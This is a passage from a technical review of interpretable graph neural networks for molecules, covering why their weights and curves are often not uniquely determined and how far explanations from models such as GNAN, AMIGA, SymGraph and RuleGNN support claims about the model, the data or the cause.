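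$$s = (\beta + 18\,w_C) + (w_T - 3\,w_C)\,T.$$

The predictions determine the values of the two brackets, 0 and 3, but not the three numbers inside them. Cyclopropanol, whose atoms have different numbers of neighbours, would distinguish all three models. The ambiguity therefore depends on which graphs are in the data.

Other dependences hold for every molecule. A connected molecule with $n$ atoms and $r$ independent rings has $n - 1 + r$ bonds. In a model that counts atoms, bonds and rings, a weight of 2 on rings therefore gives the same predictions as adding 2 to the weight on bonds, −2 to the weight on atoms and 2 to the constant.

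ShareGNN has this kind of dependence built in. It gives "carbon receives from hydrogen at distance 1" and "hydrogen receives from carbon at distance 1" separate weights, but the two triples occur equally often in any molecule. In the ethylene example, they contributed 0.8 and −0.6, for a total of 0.2. Changing the first encoder weight from 0.2 to 0.05 and the second from 0.3 to 0 makes the contributions 0.2 and 0, which leaves the total unchanged. Without tanh, the two sets of weights would give the same prediction for every molecule. With tanh, the predictions can differ, but only slightly when the node values are small.

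Seiffarth's best model for NCI1 has 389,263 weights. The dataset has 4,110 molecules with two class scores each, so even knowing every score exactly would give only 8,220 conditions on those weights. If two triples each occur once, in the same molecule and with the same receiving atom, only the sum of their encoder weights affects the scores.

Even weights that the data determine can change sign with the counting rule. Curticapean and colleagues point out that every non-induced copy of a pattern lies inside an induced pattern on the same nodes, which may have extra edges. A non-induced chain is therefore either an induced chain or part of a triangle, and each triangle contains three of them. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on triangles and 1 on induced chains. If the same model is written with non-induced chains, its weights are −2 on triangles and 1 on chains. Adding a triangle raises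 the model's output by 1 if the number of induced chains stays the same, but lowers it by 2 if the number of non-induced chains stays the same.

Larger patterns have many such ties. Hočevar and Demšar (2017), in *Combinatorial algorithm for counting small induced graphs and orbits*, derive linear equations that link the numbers of times a node occupies each position in patterns of a given size. Given the number of neighbours that certain nodes share, a program needs to count only one of these positions directly and can calculate the rest. *Comparing methods for comparing networks* reports that Yaveroğlu and colleagues found some of the 73 positions in patterns of two to five nodes to be redundant. A longer list of patterns therefore adds less information than its length suggests, and allows more combinations of weights to give the same predictions.

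### Counts that are only correlated

Most counts don't determine each other exactly but are still correlated. The weights are then identifiable in principle, but small random variations in the data can change their estimates a lot. In ordinary linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimated weight is $1/(1-r^2)$ times what it would be without the correlation, or about 5 times for $r = 0.9$ and 50 times for $r = 0.99$.

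Statisticians face this problem when they model social networks with exponential random graph models, in which the probability of a network depends on a weighted sum of pattern counts. *Rejoinder to Discussion of "A Tale of Two Datasets"* (2023) responds to a concern that correlations between these counts had distorted the weights on two-leaf stars and triangles in small networks. Its main conclusions about stars, triangles and network size held up under checks that included tests of whole groups of terms, such as whether any of the triangle terms mattered. Correlated counts therefore do not always invalidate an analysis, but checks like these are needed to find out whether they do.

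In additive models, the problem is called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of curves $g_i$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, for which

$$c_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) = 0$$

throughout the data. Adding these curves to a trained model changes every plot and no prediction. For the six-node graphs, −18 plus three times the triangles plus the chains is such a combination. Curves can also cancel in ways that straight lines cannot, so an additive model has more of these combinations than a weighted sum of the same counts.

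Siems and colleagues tested neural additive models on artificial data in which the target was equal to one feature and a second feature had no effect. The models found the correct feature when the two were independent, but used both when they were identical. The researchers then penalised correlation between the transformed features. With identical features, this made the models use just one, but the one they used varied with the random starting weights. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models used the correct one more often than the other. At moderate strength, the penalty barely affected accuracy.

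A low correlation does not rule out concurvity. In another test, one feature was a random number $Z$ and the other was its absolute value $|Z|$, which was also the target. These features are uncorrelated, but a nonlinear function can turn the first into the second. The two learned contributions had a correlation of 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue against trusting the model that the penalty selects. They generated data with seven features, of which only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ affected the target directly. $X_5$ was the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise, so $X_3$ could take its place. Neural additive models had a typical error of 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Accuracy therefore could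 not have shown which model described the true process. In a dataset of molecules, the number of six-membered rings and the number of carbons with three neighbours might be related in a similar way.

Interactions between features can be even harder to identify. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, trained ordinary networks to predict house prices and measured how much the effect of each feature depended on the others. A mild penalty on this dependence removed 91% of it and raised the squared error by only 0.008, from about 0.37. Most of the interactions a user would have found in the original network were therefore unnecessary for its accuracy.

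### The sign of an encoder weight

Better data would not remove the ambiguity in ShareGNN's signs, because it holds for every graph. With one encoder layer, the score for class $c$ before the final tanh is

$$s_c(G) = \beta_c + \frac1n \sum_i \omega_{c,\,l(i)}\, \tanh\Big(b_{l(i)} + \sum_j W_G(i,j)\,x_j\Big).$$

The tanh function is odd, so $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Changing the sign of every encoder weight and every encoder constant $b$ therefore changes the sign of every node's value. If the decoder weights $\omega$ also change sign, each product in the sum stays the same. The predictions are then unchanged, with the constants $\beta_c$ kept as they were.

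In the ethylene example, a weight of −0.4 between hydrogens raised the score because hydrogen's decoder weight was −0.5. Reversing the signs of both weights, and of the other weights on signals to hydrogen, changes each hydrogen's value from −0.1 to 0.1, but each hydrogen still contributes 0.05 to the score. The carbon weights can stay the same. When the encoder and decoder use the same labels, each label's signs can flip independently in this way, so $L$ labels allow $2^L$ equivalent sets of weights. The best model for NCI1 uses the same labels, about 4,000, in both places.

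This affects how to read drawings of trained weights. For a molecule from DHFR, Seiffarth draws the three largest positive encoder weights as red arrows and the three most negative as blue ones. An equally good model would have the colours swapped. Readers can't tell from the colour alone which class an arrow counts towards, because that also depends on the decoder weights of the receiving atom.

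Repeating the training may not reveal the problem. In the experiments on real data, every weight except the constants starts at 0.001, so the order of the training graphs is the only source of randomness. Separate runs may therefore produce similar signs. But if these weights had started at −0.001 and the graphs had come in the same order, the weights would have had the opposite signs throughout training and the predictions would have been identical. Agreement between runs is therefore partly due to the shared starting point.

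Even a well-defined sign is useful only if the reader knows how the dataset codes its classes. In AMIGA's experiments on Mutagenicity, a positive score means "not mutagenic", whereas Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, using the same dataset, interpret positive values in their GNAN as mutagenic.

### The scale of a curve

GNAN multiplies feature curves by a distance curve. Doubling every feature curve and halving the distance curve leaves their products unchanged. In the ethanol example, the values for carbon and oxygen become 2 and −4, the distance curve becomes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and the molecule still scores 0.55. The scaling factor can also be negative, which turns all the plots upside down.

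The height of a single GNAN curve therefore can't be interpreted without the other curve. Rescaling a given set of curves doesn't change the ratios between feature values or between distance weights, so oxygen's value is still −2 times carbon's, and a neighbour still has half the weight of the atom itself. With several classes, each class has its own feature and distance curves, so the scale can differ between classes. In the model for diabetes papers, the curve for "insulin" could be twice as high for one type of diabetes as for another only because the first type's distance curve is half as high.

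ShareGNN has an approximate version of this problem. Doubling the encoder weights and halving the decoder weights changes the predictions little if the node values are close to zero, and would not change them at all without tanh.

### Constants that move between terms

In any sum of curves, raising one curve by a constant and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. This is harmless if a reader looks only at the shapes of the curves, but people often read meaning into whether a value is above or below zero, which the shift can change.

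GNAN's plot for Mutagenicity, for example, has one bar for each of the 14 elements. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues fix the bars' heights by setting each element's feature curve to zero for atoms of other elements and putting the remainder into the constant, −5.6672. But every atom is exactly one element, so each atom gets the constant and one bar. Raising all 14 bars by 1 and lowering the constant to −6.6672 would leave every prediction the same. The researchers describe nitrogen and phosphorus as slightly protective, but a different constant could make their bars positive. Only the differences between bars would stay the same.

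The same thing can happen between classes. If a model has one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, only the differences between scores matter. In a model with two classes, weights of 1.5 and 1 on a ring give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0. The second class has a positive weight in the first version, although each additional ring makes that class less likely.

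When a model includes interactions, whole effects can move, not just constants. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2).$$

The separate effect of $x_1$ is positive on the left and negative on the right, where the interaction offsets the difference. GNAN's plots obscure separate effects in a similar way. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues consider a feature curve $3 + x$ and a distance curve $2 + u$. The product of the two curves is $6 + 2x + 3u + xu$, which contains a constant, an effect of the feature alone, an effect of distance alone and a joint effect, but neither curve's plot shows these four parts.

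### Centring the curves

The standard remedy is to require every curve to average zero over some reference set, such as the training data, and to add the average removed from each curve to the constant. Raising a centred curve would then break this rule. An interaction must average zero over each of its variables while the others stay fixed. If $x_2$ averages zero, then $x_1(x_2+2)$ averages $2x_1$ over $x_2$, so $2x_1$ must move into the separate effect of $x_1$, which leaves only the version on the left.

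Centring can be done after training because it doesn't change the predictions of an ordinary additive model. *SCAN* (2026) does this for a network that contains interactions between many variables. Park and colleagues instead build the centring rule into the network. They trained their model and neural additive models repeatedly on nine datasets and measured how much the curves varied. Their model's curves varied less on all nine. On house prices, for example, the variation score was 0.012 for their model and 0.045 for the neural additive model. On three artificial datasets, they also tested whether versions of the models with interactions between pairs of features ranked the terms that mattered above those that didn't. A random ranking would score 0.5. Their model scored between 0.94 and 1, and the neural additive model scored between 0.31 and 0.38.

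*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) found a similar improvement in stability with centred sums of decision trees. In both studies, the models being compared also used different kinds of curves, which may account for some of the gain. Stable curves can also be wrong. Di Cecco reports that several different methods of fitting an additive model agree on its curves. This is some evidence that the curves are correct, but methods that are all biased towards smooth curves could agree even where the data don't determine the curves.

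### AMIGA's uniqueness theorem

AMIGA has three channels, for a node's features, its patterns and their interaction. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that centring makes these channels unique. Let $g(x,c)$ be the contribution of a node with features $x$ and pattern counts $c$. Then $g$ splits in exactly one way into a constant $m$, a feature term $F(x)$, a pattern term $S(c)$ and an interaction $I(x,c)$, provided that $F$ and $S$ average zero and that $I$ averages zero over $x$ for every $c$ and over $c$ for every $x$.

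The idea is the same as for a table of numbers with features as rows and pattern counts as columns. The constant $m$ is the average of the whole table, $F$ is the difference between each row's average and $m$, $S$ is the same difference for each column, and $I$ is what remains in each cell. No other solution exists. If there were two, the differences between their four corresponding terms would add up to zero in every cell. Because of the centring, the average product of any two of these differences is zero, so squaring the sum and averaging it over the table leaves only the four average squares. These are never negative and add up to zero, so each of them is zero and the two solutions are the same.

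The averages give every training molecule equal weight, so a molecule with 400 atoms counts no more than one with four. They also treat features and counts as independent, so the table includes combinations that never occur. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the function $g$ is known, and the predictions may not determine $g$.

Suppose half the atoms in the reference are carbons and half are oxygens, and no oxygen in the data is in a triangle. The last cell of the table is then free:

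| | Carbon, no triangle | Carbon in a triangle | Oxygen, no triangle | Oxygen in a triangle (never occurs) | Effect of a triangle in the pattern channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two models agree on every molecule in the data. In model A, triangles raise the score regardless of the element. In model B, triangles have no effect on average, and the whole difference comes from the interaction between triangle and element. By the theorem, each model has unique channels, but this doesn't show which model is right. The channels also depend on the reference. If 90% of the reference atoms were carbons, the effect of a triangle in model B would be 0.8 instead of 0.

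The theorem also doesn't cover the curves for individual patterns, as Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. In a graph whose nodes all have three neighbours, a node in $t$ triangles is in $9 - 3t$ induced chains, so part of the triangle curve can move to the chain curve without changing the pattern channel. In their example of a molecule with three bromines, the theorem covers the reported totals of −0.70 for features, 0.12 for patterns and −2.25 for interactions, but not the statement that one motif contributes −0.64 at each bromine, since an equivalent set of curves might assign some of that to the other motifs.

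Centring also has a drawback for whole graphs. A constant of 0.1 per atom adds 0.4 to cyclopropanol and 1.0 to decalin, so moving it into the overall constant changes the predictions. AMIGA removes this constant from every atom, so the model has no term for molecule size itself.

### Penalties on the weights

AMIGA's interaction is the product of a feature function $A$ and a pattern function $B$. A sparsity penalty settles how scale is divided between them, which centring alone does not. The penalty is the sum of the average absolute values of all the curves, and training keeps it small. If $A$'s curves contribute 4 and $B$'s contribute 1, halving $A$ and doubling $B$ gives 2 and 2, which lowers the penalty from 5 to 4. The penalty is always lowest when the two contributions are equal. The signs of $A$ and $B$ can still flip together without changing their product.

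Adding a penalty can also single out one set of weights for the six-node graphs, but the choice may be arbitrary. The sum of the absolute weights is smallest with 0 on triangles and −1 on chains, because chains are more numerous and need a smaller weight. If both counts are first rescaled to have the same spread, this penalty is the same for a weight of 3 on triangles alone, −1 on chains alone, and any mixture in between. Penalising the squares of the rescaled weights gives a unique answer, 1.5 on triangles and −0.5 on chains. All of these weights fit the data equally well, so that answer comes from the form of the penalty.

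According to *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017), Buja and colleagues proved in 1989 that an additive model with quadratic penalties has unique curves if there is no concurvity. For a penalty that favours curves made of a few simple pieces, the 2017 paper proves uniqueness if there are also no similar dependences among the pieces.

### Reporting contributions instead of weights

Reporting a quantity that stays the same across equivalent models avoids many of these problems. For ShareGNN, sign flips don't change the product of an encoder weight and a decoder weight. With two classes, multiplying the encoder weight by the difference between the receiver's two decoder weights shows which class an arrow favours, at least while tanh is nearly linear. Adding the products for "carbon receives from hydrogen" and "hydrogen receives from carbon" also removes the arbitrary split between the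 two directions. For GNAN, the heatmap of feature values multiplied by distance values has no arbitrary scale, although its zero point still depends on where the constant goes.

Products of weights and counts don't help when the counts depend on one another. In the three models of the six-node graphs, triangles contribute 6, 0 or 12 to the prism's score. Only the combined effect of triangles and chains is the same in all three models, and it makes the prism score 6 more than $K_{3,3}$. Reporting one contribution for the group is safer for such patterns. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several models that predict about equally well, so that they can see which conclusions the models share and use their own knowledge to choose among the conclusions that differ.

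### Recovering effects that are known

AMIGA closely recovered the known effects in the 2,000 random graphs, which shows that these ambiguities can be small under good conditions. For a node with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $h_1$ induced chains and $h_2$ triangles, the true contribution was

$$3\sin(x_1) + 3\big(1-e^{-h_1/5}\big) + 3\tanh(x_2)\big(1-e^{-h_2/2}\big).$$

The model's average prediction error was 1.02. Noise in the targets alone would produce an error of about 0.98, so the model could not have predicted much better.

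Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues had to put the learned and true terms on the same baseline before comparing them, because the true effects are zero when a feature or count is zero, whereas AMIGA's average zero over the training data. The conversion changes the shape of the feature curves as well as their height, because part of the interaction moves into them. It also produces a constant for each node, which they could add to the overall constant only because every graph had 12 nodes. After the conversion, all three kinds of term had typical errors below 0.1, and the curves for effects that did not exist stayed close to zero.

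The test was easy partly because the features were independent of the structure, so any feature value could occur with any count. The nodes also had varying numbers of neighbours, so the chain and triangle counts did not determine each other. But in molecules, a hydrogen atom normally has a single bond and is never in a triangle, so even unlimited data on real molecules would not show what a model should predict for a hydrogen atom in a triangle.

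## What a weight explains: the model, the data or the cause

Suppose a model's predictions determine its weights, and triangles have a weight of 3. A chemist could still interpret this weight in three ways. As a claim about the model, it means that each triangle added 3 to the score. As a claim about the data, it means that molecules with triangles tend to be mutagenic. As a claim about the cause, it means that completing a triangle in a molecule would make the molecule more likely to cause mutations. If the contributions add up exactly to the score, the claim about the model is true by arithmetic, but the claims about the data and the cause need separate evidence.

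### A large weight on an uninformative pattern

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal $s$ mixed with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

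$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains none of the brain signal, yet its weight has the same magnitude as the first channel's. According to the paper, a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a suppressor variable as one that has no statistical association with the target but is related to a variable that has one. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model has to correct for age, so it gives age a weight even though age does not predict the disease.

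The same thing can happen with pattern counts. Suppose that a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it has a three-membered ring containing an oxygen, but that the list of patterns contains only triangles of any kind, triangles made of three carbons, and oxygen atoms. A dataset consists of these four molecules in equal numbers:

| Molecule | Triangles | All-carbon triangles | Oxygen atoms | Mutagenic in this example |
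|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclopropanol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Propylene oxide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclopropyloxirane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only weights that reproduce the last column are 1 for triangles, −1 for all-carbon triangles and 0 for oxygen atoms, with a constant of 0. The −1 subtracts the all-carbon triangles, which are harmless but included in the triangle count. It doesn't show that carbon rings are protective. Half of the mutagenic molecules and half of the harmless ones contain an all-carbon triangle, so this count alone doesn't help to predict the class.

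These weights are unique, unlike those for $K_{3,3}$ and the prism. The −1 is also correct when read as the effect of adding one all-carbon triangle while all other counts stay the same. If the total number of triangles is fixed, the new carbon ring must replace an oxygen ring, which lowers the score. Attaching a carbon ring to propylene oxide instead raises both counts by 1, so the score stays at 1.

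This kind of suppression easily arises with lists of patterns because small patterns occur inside larger ones. A house-shaped motif contains a triangle, for instance, so a model given both counts may use one to correct the other. The number of atoms can have the same role as age in the medical example, because large molecules contain more of almost every pattern.

A suppressor can even get the largest weight in the model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels has the covariance matrix

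$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a given amount of noise in the second channel, the noise in the first averages −0.30/0.15 = −2 times that amount. Adding twice the second channel to the first therefore cancels the part of the first channel's noise that can be predicted from the second, which reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, although the second channel's correlation with the class was only 0.04 in the sample. The first channel's correlation was 0.83, and the weighted sum's was 0.92.

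### Covariances answer a different question

Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models, which describe how a signal produces the measurements, from backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. Classifiers are backward models. To find out where the signal is present, one has to convert the classifier into a forward model, which for a single linear score $f(x)$ means calculating

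$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

for every input $x_j$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that this gives a suppressor no importance in a simple two-feature problem. For the four molecules, the covariance with the score is 0.25 for triangles and 0 for all-carbon triangles, as one would hope.

The model gives oxygen atoms a weight of 0, but their covariance is 0.125. The covariance is positive because oxygen atoms are more common in the mutagenic molecules, even though they played no part in the model's calculation. Replacing weights with covariances therefore avoids one possible mistake but introduces another. Somebody who wants to know how the model works and which patterns go with the class needs both numbers.

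Explanation methods for more complex models have the same difficulty, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* examines two common measures. One changes a feature's value and records how much the output changes, and the other shuffles a feature's values among the examples. Both gave more importance to the informative feature than to the suppressor, but they still gave the suppressor some. This is the right result for a test of faithfulness, because the model does depend on the suppressor, and it is an error only if someone takes it as a fact about the data.

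*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that suppressors refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes too far if "interpret" means understanding how the model reaches its score, since the subtraction of harmless rings in the example above is easy to follow. But people usually interpret a model of molecules to learn about molecules, and for that purpose the criticism is justified.

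### Adding one bond to a ring

Causal claims have a further problem, which is that patterns rarely change one at a time. Take a ring of six nodes and add an edge between two opposite nodes:

| Pattern | Ring | Ring with the extra edge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs at distance 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Pairs at distance 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs at distance 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chains of three nodes | 6 | 10 |
| Cycles of four nodes | 0 | 2 |
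| Induced cycles of six nodes | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on cycles of four nodes, −0.6 on chains of three, and 0 on everything else. The new edge creates two four-cycles, which add 2 to the score, and four chains, which subtract 2.4. The score falls by 0.4, even though four-cycles have a positive weight.

The extra bond would change even more in a real molecule. It turns the carbon skeleton of cyclohexane into that of bicyclo[2.2.0]hexane, and each of the two carbons it joins loses a hydrogen. Many pairs of carbon and hydrogen atoms disappear, and others are now closer together. Replacing an atom with a different element keeps the shape but changes every distance triple that involves the atom.

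After such a change, a program can recount all the patterns and calculate exactly what score the model would give the altered molecule. Whether that molecule would cause more mutations in bacteria depends on chemistry, and the model may have learned a correlation that isn't causal. For example, suppose that nitro groups cause mutations and are usually attached to benzene rings, and that the list of patterns includes benzene rings but not nitro groups. The ring will get a positive weight because molecules with rings are mutagenic more often, but adding a benzene ring to a harmless molecule needn't make it mutagenic.

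Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest treating AMIGA's contributions as hypotheses and testing them by altering graphs in a controlled way under explicit causal assumptions. For molecules, the most convincing test would be to make two compounds that differ in a single group and try both on bacteria.

### GNAN's metals

The Mutagenicity dataset is useful for comparing these claims because researchers have interpreted several models of it. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude from GNAN's bars for the 14 elements that calcium, sodium and lithium are associated with a higher risk of mutations, and nitrogen and phosphorus with a slightly lower one. Their heatmap of elements and distances also shows a positive effect for atoms next to a calcium atom.

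This is a sound description of the trained model, apart from the arbitrary zero point of the bars, but a weak description of the data. Most organic compounds contain no metal, so the three highest bars may depend on very few molecules. Sodium and lithium also tend to appear in salts, so a bar for sodium might reflect whatever else the salt contains.

Resampling the dataset could show how much the bars depend on a few molecules. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues drew 200 random resamples to calculate 95% confidence intervals, which they show for the distance curve. The same method would show whether the difference between calcium and carbon is larger than expected by chance, but not whether calcium itself or something that accompanies it matters.

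Even the direction of the effects is uncertain, because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues do not say how they coded the classes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues state that label 1 in this dataset means "not mutagenic", but Geng and colleagues state that it means "mutagenic". Both used the version in a public collection called TUDataset, so one of them is probably mistaken. If label 1 means "not mutagenic" in Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' data too, the metals lower the predicted risk and nitrogen raises it. That reading is a guess, but it would make more sense chemically, since nitro and nitroso groups both contain nitrogen.

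They also draw two individual molecules, with each atom sized by its importance. A ring of carbons stands out in one, and an NO₂ group in the other. Chemists associate both with mutations, so the drawings are plausible. But GNAN has no term for a ring or an NO₂ group. Its calculation involves carbons, nitrogens and oxygens in certain positions, and the viewer recognises the groups they form.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend GNAN for finding errors. If chemists already knew that calcium lowers the risk, they could spot a mistake in the model from a high bar for calcium. This use is safer than drawing chemical conclusions, because it only requires the claim about the model to be true. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also suggest choosing among accurate models by how well they agree with existing knowledge. That may produce better models, but the chosen model's agreement with what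 chemists know is then no longer evidence of a discovery.

### Three bromines in AMIGA

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues work through one molecule from the same dataset in full. It contains three bromine atoms, and most of its score comes from an interaction between bromine and $m_3$, one of the four mined motifs.

| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Features (elements alone) | −0.70 |
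| Structure (motifs alone) | 0.12 |
| Interaction of elements and motifs | −2.25 |
| Constant | 0.67 |
| Score | −2.16 |

A positive score means "not mutagenic" here, so −2.16 corresponds to about a 90% probability that the molecule is mutagenic. The interaction with $m_3$ contributes −0.64 at each bromine, or −1.92 in total, and each bromine's overall contribution is −0.87. A nitrogen adds −0.40 through its element alone, and the motifs' own effects nearly cancel.

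This is an unusually complete account of a prediction. Without the −1.92, the score would be −0.24 and the probability about 56%, so the combination of bromine and $m_3$ accounts for most of the model's confidence. However, the 56% does not describe a real molecule, because nobody can remove the interaction while keeping the bromines, the motif and everything else the same.

The curves for the whole model show that the effect of $m_3$ depends on the atom. As an atom's participation count rises, the interaction becomes positive for fluorine and negative for iodine, bromine and sulfur. To check whether the data follow the same pattern, one could compare how often molecules are mutagenic when their bromines are in many, few or no occurrences of $m_3$. Since some motifs overlap, the curve for $m_3$ might partly correct for another motif, just as the weight on carbon triangles corrected for harmless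 rings.

The chemical meaning is less clear. A bromine attached to a chain of carbons can react with DNA much more easily than one attached to a benzene ring, and a chemist would want to know which kind the model detects. AMIGA's motifs ignore elements and bond types, so the model can distinguish them only if the shapes around them differ. "Bromine in $m_3$" may roughly indicate one of these kinds, or some other property of brominated compounds in the dataset.

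### SymGraph's rules and known toxicophores

SymGraph's rules are closer to the terms chemists use. On Mutagenicity, Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph found aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings that include an atom other than carbon. All three are known toxicophores, groups of atoms that make a molecule toxic. On BBBP, the dataset about entering the brain from the blood, SymGraph's rules for molecules that stay out involve carboxylic acids, hemiacetals and branched molecules with several OH groups. Geng and colleagues describe the patterns that LogiX-GIN found as generic, such as benzene rings and chains containing nitrogen.

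The match with known toxicophores is better evidence about the data than a highlighted ring in one molecule, since a rule has to hold for many molecules. But it is not independent. To show that the three groups are toxicophores, Geng and colleagues cite a 2005 paper in which Kazius, McGuire and Bursi derived a list of such groups, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues cite the same paper as the source of the Mutagenicity dataset. SymGraph therefore seems to have rediscovered patterns that chemists had already derived from largely the same compounds. This confirms that SymGraph can find real regularities, but not that they hold for other molecules.

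The causal claim is believable because chemists know how these groups take part in reactions that damage DNA. SymGraph does not use this knowledge, and it would have found the same rules if a harmless group had happened to occur in the same molecules.

It would also help to know how many of SymGraph's rules match no known toxicophore, because a model with hundreds of predicates is likely to contain a few that resemble one by chance. In a fairer test, chemists would judge the predicates that matter most for accuracy without knowing which model they came from, and the results would be compared with those for random predicates of similar size.

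The names of the groups can also be more specific than the rules. One predicate from BBBP requires an oxygen in a central position and at least two carbon–carbon bonds among four surrounding positions. Geng and colleagues draw it on one molecule, where a chemist will see a particular group, but molecules with different atoms in the remaining positions also satisfy these conditions. The reader can look up the conditions and check, which is an advantage over a highlighted subgraph.

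### RuleGNN's arrows on DHFR

The DHFR dataset consists of molecules that chemists tested as inhibitors of the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase. Seiffarth draws RuleGNN's encoder weights as arrows on three random molecules from the test set, first showing all the arrows and then only the largest. The largest arrows run from outer atoms to atoms in rings, and some ring atoms seem to receive more of them than others. Seiffarth leaves open whether these connections mean anything chemically. A similar drawing for IMDB-BINARY, a dataset of social networks, shows arrows towards a few central people, and Seiffarth suggests investigating whether these people have a special role.

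This caution is appropriate because the arrows do not fully support even a claim about the model. They show only the encoder weights, so a thick arrow can lead to an atom that has almost no effect on the score because its decoder weight is near zero.

There is also no baseline. Typical drug molecules consist of rings with other atoms attached, so many of the possible arrows run from an outer atom to a ring. One could train the same network on DHFR with the classes randomly shuffled and draw its largest weights. If those arrows also pointed to the rings, they would reflect the shape of the molecules or the choice of labels. If they didn't, the original arrows would at least be related to the class, and it would be worth asking a chemist about them.

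### Scores on planted houses

Nobody knows all the reasons why real molecules are mutagenic, so researchers often test explanations on artificial graphs. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues use BA-Reg 1 and BA-Reg 2, the two sets of graphs on which they also tested AMIGA's separate terms. Both sets contain planted "houses" (a triangle on top of a square). The target in BA-Reg 1 is the sum of the node features inside a house, and in BA-Reg 2 it is the number of houses.

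They ranked the nodes of each test graph by importance and calculated the chance that a node in a house ranks above a node outside one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. For comparison, they applied two post-hoc methods, GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients, to a trained GIN. Integrated Gradients gradually increases the inputs from zero to their actual values and adds up the effects on the output. The table also gives each model's average prediction error.

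| Model and explanation | Ranking score, BA-Reg 1 | Prediction error, BA-Reg 1 | Ranking score, BA-Reg 2 | Prediction error, BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GIN, GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 108.4 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GIN, Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 108.4 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 372.1 | 0.45 | 8.87 |
| G-NAMRFF | 0.50 | 441.2 | 0.54 | 4.91 |

AMIGA's rankings were almost perfect and hardly varied between runs, while most of the others varied by 0.1 or more. But the test suits AMIGA very well. A house has five nodes, the largest size that AMIGA can count, and its three terms can express both targets exactly. If the houses had one more node, AMIGA could not count them and would have to rely on their parts.

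The low scores for GNAN and G-NAMRFF do not show that their explanations are wrong. Both models predicted worse than, or only slightly better than, AMIGA with its feature term alone (errors of 449.5 and 5.15), which cannot detect houses. They evidently did not learn to use the houses properly, so a faithful explanation of either model should not pick them out. The ranking score measures plausibility, and here it mostly reflects whether the model solved the task.

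On BA-Reg 2, however, GIN's error was only 0.17, so it must have used something closely tied to the number of houses. GNNExplainer found the houses only moderately well, and Integrated Gradients ranked nodes outside the houses higher 78% of the time. The two methods gave nearly opposite rankings for the same trained networks. Integrated Gradients may have done so badly because it attributes the output to node features, which are irrelevant to the number of houses. AMIGA has the advantage that its contributions are part of the calculation, so no separate explanation method has to be chosen.

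The scores don't measure the size or direction of an effect, because Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues ranked AMIGA's nodes by the absolute value of their contributions. A model that counted every house as −1 would get the same ranking score as one that counted it as +1. Their other experiment, in which AMIGA recovered known effects in random graphs, is better evidence on size.

The researchers planted the houses in these datasets and calculated the target from them, so a house is associated with the target and also causes it. If an accurate model uses houses, the claims about the model, the data and the cause are all true. In Mutagenicity, a pattern can be associated with the class because a harmful group tends to occur nearby, or get a weight because it corrects another count. Success on planted houses shows that AMIGA can locate a pattern when neither complication arises.

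### What readers make of the explanations

All these models are supposed to help people, so they should be tested with people, but there is little evidence of this kind. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues write that humans can fully understand GNAN, and support this with figures they interpret themselves. Geng and colleagues mention regular feedback from domain experts on software that translates SymGraph's rules into a standard chemical notation, but give no results.

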